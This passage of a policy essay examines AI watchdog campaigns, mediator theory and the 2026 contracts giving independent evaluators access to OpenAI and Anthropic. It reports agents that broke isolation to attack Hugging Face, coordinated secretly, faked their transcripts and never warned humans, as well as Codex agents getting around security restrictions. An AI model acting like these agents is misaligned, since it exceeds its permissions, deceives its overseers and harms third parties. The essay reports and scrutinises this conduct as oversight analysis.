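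The Midas Project had the better argument about procedure. A company that finds its own rule ambiguous can rewrite it before a release, but OpenAI instead explained its reading in the safety report published with the model. Showing that the model was dangerous without the safeguards would take different evidence.

After the Hugging Face attack, Johnston and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's internal models seemed to have reached "Critical", the top level in its framework. At that level OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before it continues development. In August OpenAI slowed work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, over critical cyber risk, and it rated the model Critical when it released it in September. This is close to what the watchdogs wanted, but OpenAI already knew there was a problem because its own agents had just broken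 into another company.

The September complaint was narrower and easier to check. In May OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet the California law and the European code. The framework sets risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the Midas Project looked for these tiers in the safety documents for Astra and two earlier releases and found none. OpenAI answered that it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of its approach. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no separate category for loss of control, the risk that had just materialised.

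OpenAI may have assigned a tier without publishing it, so the omission does not prove that nobody did the assessment. But outsiders can't tell whether Astra has the safeguards its tier requires. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a short table.

Bonta's lawsuit in November did not clearly take up any of these complaints. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him saying that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions the Midas Project or SB 53 in its report on the suit. SB 53 may still come up, because Bonta is suing under the unfair competition law, which lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. So far the Midas Project can claim to have put several specific allegations on the record and made OpenAI answer them publicly, but no official has upheld any of them.

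The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, having already backed stronger versions in New York and Illinois. Campaigners who defended the law may see this as a victory. OpenAI also has commercial reasons, since a stricter law binds its rivals, and the company hopes that compatible state laws will grow into one national standard.

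### Letters and protests

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and no laboratory announced a pause. Altman said that the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time. The companies responded much more warmly to the staff statement of July 2026, which didn't ask them to do anything.

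In 2025 the protest group PauseAI argued that Google had broken the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Dozens of people demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. In August, TIME reported, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint. Google said it was honouring its commitments. It had published the report in April, so the protest did not prompt it. But PauseAI did get 60 legislators to treat a voluntary pledge as something a company can break, which may matter more when Parliament next debates an AI bill.

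### What research on corporate campaigns has found

Campaigns against AI developers are too few and too recent for statistics, but researchers have studied many campaigns against other companies. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King examined boycotts of American companies that the national press reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got more media attention and when their sales or reputation had already been falling. Media attention also had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had declined. King has estimated that about a quarter of such boycotts won some concession. The true rate is probably lower because his sample excludes boycotts that the press didn't report.

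King's result suggests that boycotts work mainly through news coverage. Few boycotts hurt sales much, and a campaigner who can get a month of coverage may not need many people to stop buying. The dispute over OpenAI's Pentagon contract fits this pattern, since OpenAI changed the wording during the bad publicity but kept the contract.

An earlier paper by King and Sarah Soule, *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), found that share prices fell by up to about 1 percent around protests between 1962 and 1990. The declines were smaller for companies that the press had already covered heavily. OpenAI already gets very heavy coverage, so another critical story may give investors little new information, but the damage to its reputation since July should make it more likely to concede. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

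Activists don't choose targets at random, which makes success rates hard to interpret. If they pick companies they expect to give in, campaigning will look more effective than it would be against other companies. *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Michael Lenox and Charles Eesley, 2009) addresses this by examining both which companies activists chose and which complied, using environmental campaigns against American firms from 1988 to 2003. Broadly, activists favoured large and heavily polluting firms, and firms with more resources were better able to hold out. This is discouraging for anyone campaigning against a frontier developer, because the largest developers attract the most campaigns and have the money to withstand them.

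Companies also respond to campaigns with publicity. In *Keeping up Appearances* (2013), Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts and found that the targets issued more press releases about their good works afterwards, particularly when the boycott had attracted a lot of coverage. Some of the extra safety announcements AI companies make after bad publicity are probably the same kind of response.

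Even defensive gestures can have lasting effects, though. McDonnell, King and Soule followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009 in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (2015). Companies that activists targeted repeatedly tended to adopt measures such as social responsibility reports and board committees, and those that did were later more receptive to activists. McDonnell and colleagues argue that these measures give power to people whose job is to monitor the company. The study can't rule out that the companies that adopted them were already more inclined to listen. If the argument is right, a weak oversight arrangement is worth more than it looks, because the people it installs will keep making demands.

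### Whether a harsh group helps a moderate one

The radical flank effect is the idea that an extreme group changes how people treat the moderates on its own side. The extreme group can help the moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by discrediting the whole cause. The sociologist Herbert Haines found signs of the helpful effect in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984). As Black activism in the United States grew more radical during the 1960s, outside donors gave more money to moderate civil rights organisations.

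Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea directly in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In each experiment, everyone read the same description of a moderate group. They also read about another group in the same movement, whose tactics and agenda could each be moderate or extreme. The researchers then measured how radical the moderate group seemed to participants, how much they identified with it and how much they supported it.

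Extreme tactics, such as destroying property or using violence, made the moderate group look less radical by contrast, and participants then identified with it and supported it more. An extreme agenda did not have this effect. This matters for AI because campaigners tend to combine very large demands with polite methods. Days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to suspend further development of AI, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. The experiments give little reason to expect the nonprofits' suit to make Bonta's look moderate, because a lawsuit is an ordinary tactic however large the plaintiffs' demands.

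The experiments also give no reason to recommend violence, because they did not test its effects on the safety of staff, a company's willingness to let outsiders into its offices, or the standing of moderates whom opponents accuse of sharing the violent group's aims. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that it linked to a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI, which said it was committed to non-violence. An evaluator seeking access to the offices that week would probably not have benefited from seeming moderate by comparison.

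Simpson and colleagues measured public opinion, and their participants had nothing at stake. A board has lawyers, a budget and often a detailed knowledge of the groups involved, so its members may not need the contrast with a radical group to recognise a moderate one. A field study by Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) has the same limit. It surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate protest group, blocked a London motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, more strongly.

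The Staples case is better evidence about boards, because Greenpeace could benefit from Rainforest Action Network's pressure without anyone at the company changing their opinion of either group. But it is a single case, and cases where companies refused both groups are less memorable.

### One group presses, another negotiates

Few groups can both threaten a company and persuade it to open its files, so movements often have different groups take on these roles. Grassroots groups had campaigned against McDonald's foam packaging for several years before the company agreed in 1990 to work with the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) on reducing its waste. EDF took no money from McDonald's and kept the right to publish its disagreements. Within months, McDonald's announced that it would drop the foam box. Some grassroots campaigners resented the credit EDF received.

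The Midas Project, Encode and PauseAI put public pressure on AI developers, while METR and Apollo Research work with developers to evaluate their models. Nobody designed this division of roles, and it has at least three weaknesses.

A campaign group may reject the deal that regulators reach with a developer. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, wanted an independent charity to control the OpenAI nonprofit's assets. It has asked Bonta to revisit his 2025 agreement with the company, which took a year to negotiate. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, a member of the coalition warned that the matter would remain "a potential liability for all current and future OpenAI investors" until he did. Not For Private Gain has concentrated on whether OpenAI is keeping to the agreement. In September it cited the Hugging Face attack among the warning signs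 that the nonprofit might not be exercising independent oversight (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

Companies may also suspect that their critics are working together, or for a rival. In the autumn of 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that OpenAI asked the Midas Project for its communications about the restructuring and for details of every former employee, congressional office and potential investor it had spoken to. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the group had appeared suddenly around the time Musk sued. Johnston, of the Midas Project, replied that the group was 19 months old and had never taken money from Musk.

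A defendant may reasonably want to know whether its opponent is paying its critics. Asking for the names of former employees goes much further, and would make a cautious engineer hesitate to contact a watchdog. Johnston said that insurance brokers then refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage. Losing insurance may be a serious threat to a small nonprofit.

Finally, a company can hold an intermediary's allies against it. The AI safety world is small, and its organisations overlap. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder and leader, sits on the panel that grades OpenAI for the Future of Life Institute, while Encode's general counsel accuses OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The grading and the accusation may both be fair, and the institute publishes the panellists' names, but OpenAI's lawyers can easily make the connection sound sinister. METR has more to lose from such a connection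 because it depends on developers for access.

Secret coordination between campaign groups and negotiators would make these problems worse, since discovery in a lawsuit can expose it. Campaign groups can help a negotiator without talking to it if they publish demands that a company can meet and an outsider can check. For example, OpenAI could respond to the Midas Project's September complaint by publishing Astra's risk tiers immediately, and an evaluator already inside the company could confirm that they are accurate. By contrast, neither METR nor Apollo could offer OpenAI anything that would satisfy a lawsuit to stop AI development.

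## Independent evaluators and the problem of being trusted by both sides

Suppose OpenAI published Astra's risk tiers and METR confirmed them. That would settle the Midas Project's complaint only if OpenAI trusted METR enough to show it the assessments, and the Midas Project trusted METR enough to accept its findings. An evaluator always has both audiences, and what reassures one can worry the other. A developer is more comfortable if it can read a report before publication, but everyone else then wonders what the draft contained. Evaluators who used to work at a developer know where to look for problems, but outsiders may doubt their independence because they still have friends there.

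### Why a neutral mediator may not be believed

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in wars, where a mediator carries messages between governments that don't believe each other. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) argues that a mediator with no stake in the dispute is the wrong choice for one common task, persuading one side to give ground because the other will otherwise fight.

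He compares two attempts to convince a leader that a military threat was real. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, Argentina's ruler, that the British would fight if there was no settlement. Galtieri answered that they wouldn't, but they did. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade to meet the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic. The Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

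Haig admitted that he sympathised with Britain. He would have wanted Argentina to expect a war whether or not one was coming, so Galtieri could learn nothing from his warning. Russia sympathised with Serbia and had no reason to exaggerate NATO's resolve. Scholars still argue over why Milosevic gave in, and Kydd cites one who doubts that the invasion threat mattered.

A neutral mediator who wants peace at any price has the same problem as Haig. In Kydd's model, country A holds 60 percent of a disputed territory and doesn't know whether country B would fight for more. The mediator has some information about B, which is right 60 percent of the time. Putting the values from Kydd's illustrations into his formulas shows what happens if A believes what it hears:

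| What the mediator has learned | If it tells A that B will fight | If it tells A that B won't fight |
|---|---|---|
| B probably won't fight | A keeps about 42 percent; 3 percent chance of war | A keeps 50 percent; 20 percent chance of war |
| B probably will fight | A keeps about 42 percent; 5 percent chance of war | A keeps 50 percent; 30 percent chance of war |

A warning makes war less likely in both cases, so a mediator who cares only about peace always gives one. A can work this out. A initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that B would fight, and an honest warning would raise that to 60 percent. A warning that A would have heard anyway leaves it at 50, so A ignores the mediator.

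A mediator who also cares how much A keeps has a reason to tell A when A can safely concede less. With these values, A can believe a mediator whose concern for A's share is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times A's own. A mediator who cares less will give false warnings, and one who cares more will urge A to stand firm even when the opponent will fight.

This reasoning applies to AI only by analogy. Developers and the people who want them overseen are not at war, and an evaluator reports evidence that others can sometimes check, while Kydd's mediator can offer only its word. But the reasoning is still useful. If METR tells OpenAI that lawmakers will act unless it gives more access, OpenAI may suspect that METR would say so anyway, since METR wants access. The same warning from a friendly investor would be more convincing. Similarly, the public learns little when a consulting firm that does business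 with a developer calls its model safe. It learns more when people known to worry about AI say so, because they would have been quick to report a problem.

A close ally of one side can seldom be a close ally of the other. Kydd notes an exception in a footnote, which is that if the parties disagree about several issues, a mediator can side with each party on a different issue. An evaluator can do something like this by sharing the developer's wish to keep its training methods secret and the public's wish to hear bad news, though these wishes conflict when the bad news is about the training methods.

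Kydd's model also suggests why good mediators are rare. Haig understood the British well because he had worked with them for years, but Argentina discounted what he said for the same reason. METR has acknowledged something similar. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a disclosure in which METR said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them.

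### Reputation and leverage

A mediator may not need to take sides to be believed if it would lose enough by lying. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* and argue that mediators from democracies are more credible partly because their press is more likely to catch them deceiving someone. Their model is more hopeful for evaluators such as METR, which has little to offer except its word and would lose most of its influence if journalists found that it had hidden a serious finding.

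An evaluator's reputation deters misconduct only if someone can discover it. Reputation protects the developer well, since the developer will notice a leak. It protects the public less, because usually only the developer knows what the evaluator saw, and the developer has no reason to expose an omission from the evaluator's report that makes it look better.

Saadia Touval and William Zartman, whose work Kydd discusses, thought neutrality mattered less than power. "Leverage is the ticket to mediation", they wrote. They argued that mediators usually care about the terms and get agreement by pressing one or both sides for concessions. Thomas Princen separates neutral mediators, who are weak, from "principal" mediators, who are powerful and have interests of their own. METR would be a neutral mediator and Bonta a principal one.

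The evidence on wars gives biased mediators some support. Kydd cites a study by Patrick Regan that associates neutral interventions with longer conflicts than biased ones, though this may be partly because neutral outsiders end up with the hardest wars. Christopher Gelpi found that a country challenging the status quo does worse in a crisis when the mediator is its ally, as one would expect from Kydd's argument. Kydd concedes that many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers, which may have used threats and rewards instead of information.

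An evaluator has a little leverage, because a developer in trouble needs an outsider whom people will believe. In August 2026, OpenAI could not have reassured people by praising its own investigation. Companies therefore have some reason not to control their evaluators too tightly, since people are unlikely to trust an evaluator that looks obedient.

### From informal pilots to employee access

Outsiders have sometimes credited evaluators with more oversight than they claimed to provide. In early 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and a Claude model for Anthropic before release, and some people took this for an audit. METR later described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, and wrote that it had not audited either model and had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight.

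METR had reason to be modest about its work on GPT-4. It worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to affect the decision to release the model. It could not give GPT-4 extra training to bring out hidden abilities, and it never tested the final version, which was better at solving problems than the versions it had seen.

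In 2024 critics complained that companies barely used outside evaluators. METR seemed to have had no special access to unreleased models since the first half of 2023. Anthropic said working with METR had taken a lot of scientific and engineering support, and some people inside the companies thought outsiders were slow. One proposal at the time was to give at least one person at METR access to a model whenever ten people at a company could use it.

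Access has improved much since then. Anthropic says METR reviewed several of its risk reports in the year before METR received employee-like access. Evaluators have also changed what they ask for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently evaluators often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release. By then a misaligned model could have done damage inside the company. Testing only the final version also reveals little about whether the company monitors its models properly, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so no check on a finished model would have caught them.

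### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of that attack is the best available test of whether an evaluator can satisfy both audiences. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their working conditions almost as carefully as their findings.

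OpenAI initially planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises. They could answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already published as suitable for any such investigation, and OpenAI added one about whether the cybersecurity test had encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreed scope left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The researchers took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

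On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the researchers began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and thought, and part of the message board the agents had set up to communicate. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and then, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries the agents had posted. The researchers wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back. Before returning, they proposed a broader collection of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting the data would take too long.

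They had time to measure the gap on the second visit, on 5 and 6 August. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three of those agents in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, a sensible method for finding a break-in that was poorly suited to learning what all the agents were doing.

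OpenAI then invited the researchers for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts that it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. They also found that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed a command or result that wasn't real. They had missed this on both earlier visits. Small-scale faking of this kind appeared in about 7 percent of the transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public would have had a report on less than a third of the activity, with no warning that agents had learned to falsify the logs.

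The published findings were bad for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The researchers found no agents that had tried to warn a human, though three to six had briefly considered it.

The researchers could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own staff. They also could not read everything, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process). They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a smaller part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's account did not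 make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not notice Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, which paraphrases others in curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations. According to the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

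In a footnote, the authors admit that fear of deterring future invitations influenced their drafting, editing and redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, though they stand by their substantive claims.

Readers can't tell which sentences are gentler as a result. But the footnote makes the rest of the report easier to believe, because an evaluator that cared only about being invited back would have left it out. Nearly everything outsiders know about the investigation's weaknesses comes from its authors.

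The footnote did not satisfy everyone. On the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also appeared, commenters complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One argued that OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny, and could refuse access next time if it disliked the result. This commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American plane crashes. Another thought the report was much better than having only the company's own account. That is a fair defence of the report, but it doesn't address the concern that OpenAI could refuse access next time. OpenAI chose to arrange the second and third visits, and a company with more to hide could have stopped after the first.

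### Whether evaluators give the companies cover

Some safety campaigners think independent evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that testing a model makes nobody safer unless a bad result has mandatory consequences, which evaluators can't impose. They also think it puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. A company that admits its product might be catastrophic should have to show that it is safe, they argue, but evaluation lets the company carry on until somebody shows that the product is dangerous. They add that legislators feel less need for a law when they hear that independent experts are checking the models, and that people who might have campaigned for one work on tests instead.

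Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suspects that METR would have to withdraw under similar rules. To Gyges, offering METR as a check on Anthropic therefore looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

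The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent work. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who gets a well-paid job offer from a company during an evaluation and also fears that a harsh report will mean no further invitations. He points out that AEF-1's check on employment misses pending job offers. A stricter rule could easily close that gap, but the fear of losing access is much harder to remove, because evaluators' own rules cannot oblige a company to invite them again. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

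Evaluators accept more of this criticism than their critics sometimes acknowledge. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the evaluators' open letter of September 2026 asking for control over findings and protection from retaliation. Apollo based its argument for employee-equivalent access on the admission that existing access was not enough.

They reply that the work is worth doing before a law exists. Legislators find it easier to require inspections when inspectors already know how to carry them out, and METR said in its early statement that it wanted to design tests that governments or other auditors could use. The record so far gives this some support, since Illinois and the European Union both wrote outside auditors or evaluators into their rules while voluntary evaluation was growing. Voluntary evaluation has at least not prevented legislation,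 though nobody can know whether the rules would have been stricter without it.

Evaluators can also publish findings that the public would otherwise have to take on the company's word. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, and it published shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. The result was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown while the assessment was under way.

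This is a weaker test of independence than it seems, because investors may be pleased to hear that a company's progress has doubled, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

### What would show who is right

The most direct evidence would be a company inviting an evaluator back on equal or better terms after a damaging report. OpenAI partly did this when it signed METR again in November, after METR's August report had brought it a week of frightening headlines. But between the report and the new agreement, OpenAI dismissed its main contact with METR, and according to Mother Jones it said the new work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time (*OpenAI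 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Outsiders can check that prediction against the next round of agreements.

Evaluators would have a stronger case if a developer delayed a release or stopped a training run because of their findings and said so publicly. OpenAI has credited outside testers with helping improve its safeguards, but no developer is known to have held back a model because an independent evaluator objected.

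The critics' claim that evaluators make laws less likely can also be tested. If members of Congress drop the FRONTIER Act's requirement for third-party evaluation because companies already use evaluators voluntarily, the critics will have been right about the effect, whatever METR intended. If Congress requires access like METR's, the evaluators can fairly claim to have shown that such access was practical.

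Kydd's argument suggests looking at an evaluator's record as a whole. If an evaluator agreed with the developer in 20 reports out of 20, readers could not tell whether the developer was always right or the evaluator would have agreed regardless. A few published disagreements would make the other reports more informative. Outsiders cannot currently count agreements and disagreements properly, because METR's earlier pilot let companies withdraw without the public knowing. Evaluators could fix much of this by publishing a list of every assessment they begin, with the date and reason for any that end early. Some developers would probably refuse to take part on those terms, so evaluators would do best to adopt the rule together.

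## The terms of the 2026 evaluation agreements, clause by clause

Evaluators can agree among themselves to list every assessment they begin, but their contracts with developers determine what they can examine and report. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated several such contracts in the autumn of 2026, and enough of the terms became public to show where each side made concessions.

### What the evaluators asked for

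On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, evaluators and academics set out their opening position in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). This was the open letter that Geoffrey Hinton signed. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, signed it too. The signatories named five minimum conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Developers do not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or pay them according to what they find.
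2. **Several viewpoints.** Each developer embeds more than one organisation, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other and with its own staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. The developer may redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
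4. **Protection from retaliation.** Developers do not sue evaluators over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive them.
5. **Privileged access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and talk to staff one to one. The exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had already adopted the forum's AEF-1 standard. A shared list helps small organisations bargain, because a developer that hears the same demand from three evaluators can't easily dismiss it as one group's quirk. But the list only helps if evaluators are prepared to turn down work, and nothing obliges them to.

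GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* on 21 September that assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Later that month, Apollo argued for access equivalent to an employee's. On 14 October METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR also wanted evaluators, ideally, to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This included training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

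### The talks in October

On 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's promise, both companies were still asking for the strict editorial control that Reuters reported. By 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have shifted, and a week later it announced terms that let METR publish without its approval.

It isn't clear what persuaded Anthropic. Amodei's promise was specific enough to compare with a draft contract, and the evaluators had asked for the same thing in writing, so both probably helped. In its denial to Reuters, Anthropic disputed the account only as a description of all its discussions, and it still claimed the right to approve reports from new firms. Both accounts can be true if the demands for strict control came up mainly in talks with new firms.

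OpenAI's reply is harder to reconcile with its recent practice. The company said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the test (METR, 2026). Reuters reported that in the summer pilot of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI may have been describing the terms it meant to offer next.

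Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out terms that those two evaluators accepted in November. These terms can be compared with OpenAI's descriptions of its work with METR and Goodfire, which Mowshowitz quotes, and with Reuters' account of Anthropic's three tiers.

| Agreement | Scope and access | Publication |
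|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation, such as one chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR, six people) | Risks, incidents and practices, with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge |
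| OpenAI with Apollo (six people, four months) | Four claims about models subverting controls; selected models, records and staff | Two reports, with redactions; staff statements need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| OpenAI with METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run first; a second assessment, of monitoring, to follow | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI with Transluce (six weeks) | OpenAI's own alignment tests; a handful of models and many transcripts | One report, on released models only, with redactions |
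| OpenAI with Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | Some findings as the work goes on; OpenAI's researchers are the main readers |

### Scope

A developer that lets evaluators look at anything risks a long search that turns up an embarrassing fact nobody was looking for. Evaluators worry that the developer will direct them only to areas without problems.

OpenAI gave each assessor a defined job. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. This approach is sensible because each claim could prove false and Apollo can say so, but it limits the assessment to what OpenAI was willing to claim.

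METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. This is a reasonable place to start, but the assessment will not cover problems that began in smaller or earlier runs. METR sets its own priorities within the run. Transluce is assessing how well OpenAI's evaluations catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by cheating).

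GovAI recommended that the first embedded assessments cover how a company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions constrain them, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's four assessments deal mainly with monitoring and alignment, and none focuses on permissions. That gap is odd, given that agents escaped from their tests over the summer and METR and Redwood had found a way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

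Anthropic's agreement with METR has by far the widest scope, since METR can assess risks, incidents and safety practices in general. With six people to do this work, METR can't examine everything, but it can at least decide for itself what to examine.

### Access to systems

In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside, through a connection that OpenAI provided. METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. By November OpenAI was offering much more access. Apollo gets relevant code and datasets, along with training run results and the rewards the model received, and can query versions of a model from partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

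OpenAI can still withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might look bad. An outsider would struggle to enforce that promise, since almost any embarrassing file at an AI company also contains some intellectual property.

Apollo and Transluce must ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed list, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. METR's team at Anthropic has company laptops and internal tools, so it can browse for material it wouldn't have known to request. METR and Redwood could measure how much was missing from OpenAI's first transcripts of the Hugging Face attack because they had the agents' full message board for comparison. An evaluator who sees only selected files can't check for omissions this way.

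Anthropic also withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR, according to Reuters. The evaluators' letter had made exceptions only for data belonging to customers and other third parties. Architecture, the design of the model's network, is a large exception in an agreement meant to cover how the company builds its models. METR can probably judge most safety practices without it, though, and Anthropic's fear of a leak is understandable, since a rival could make good use of the design.

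### Talking to staff

Engineers can explain in ten minutes what would take a week to learn from logs. They may also mention a trade secret in casual conversation, and the company would have no record of the disclosure.

Anthropic accepted this risk and is encouraging employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI did not accept it. Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

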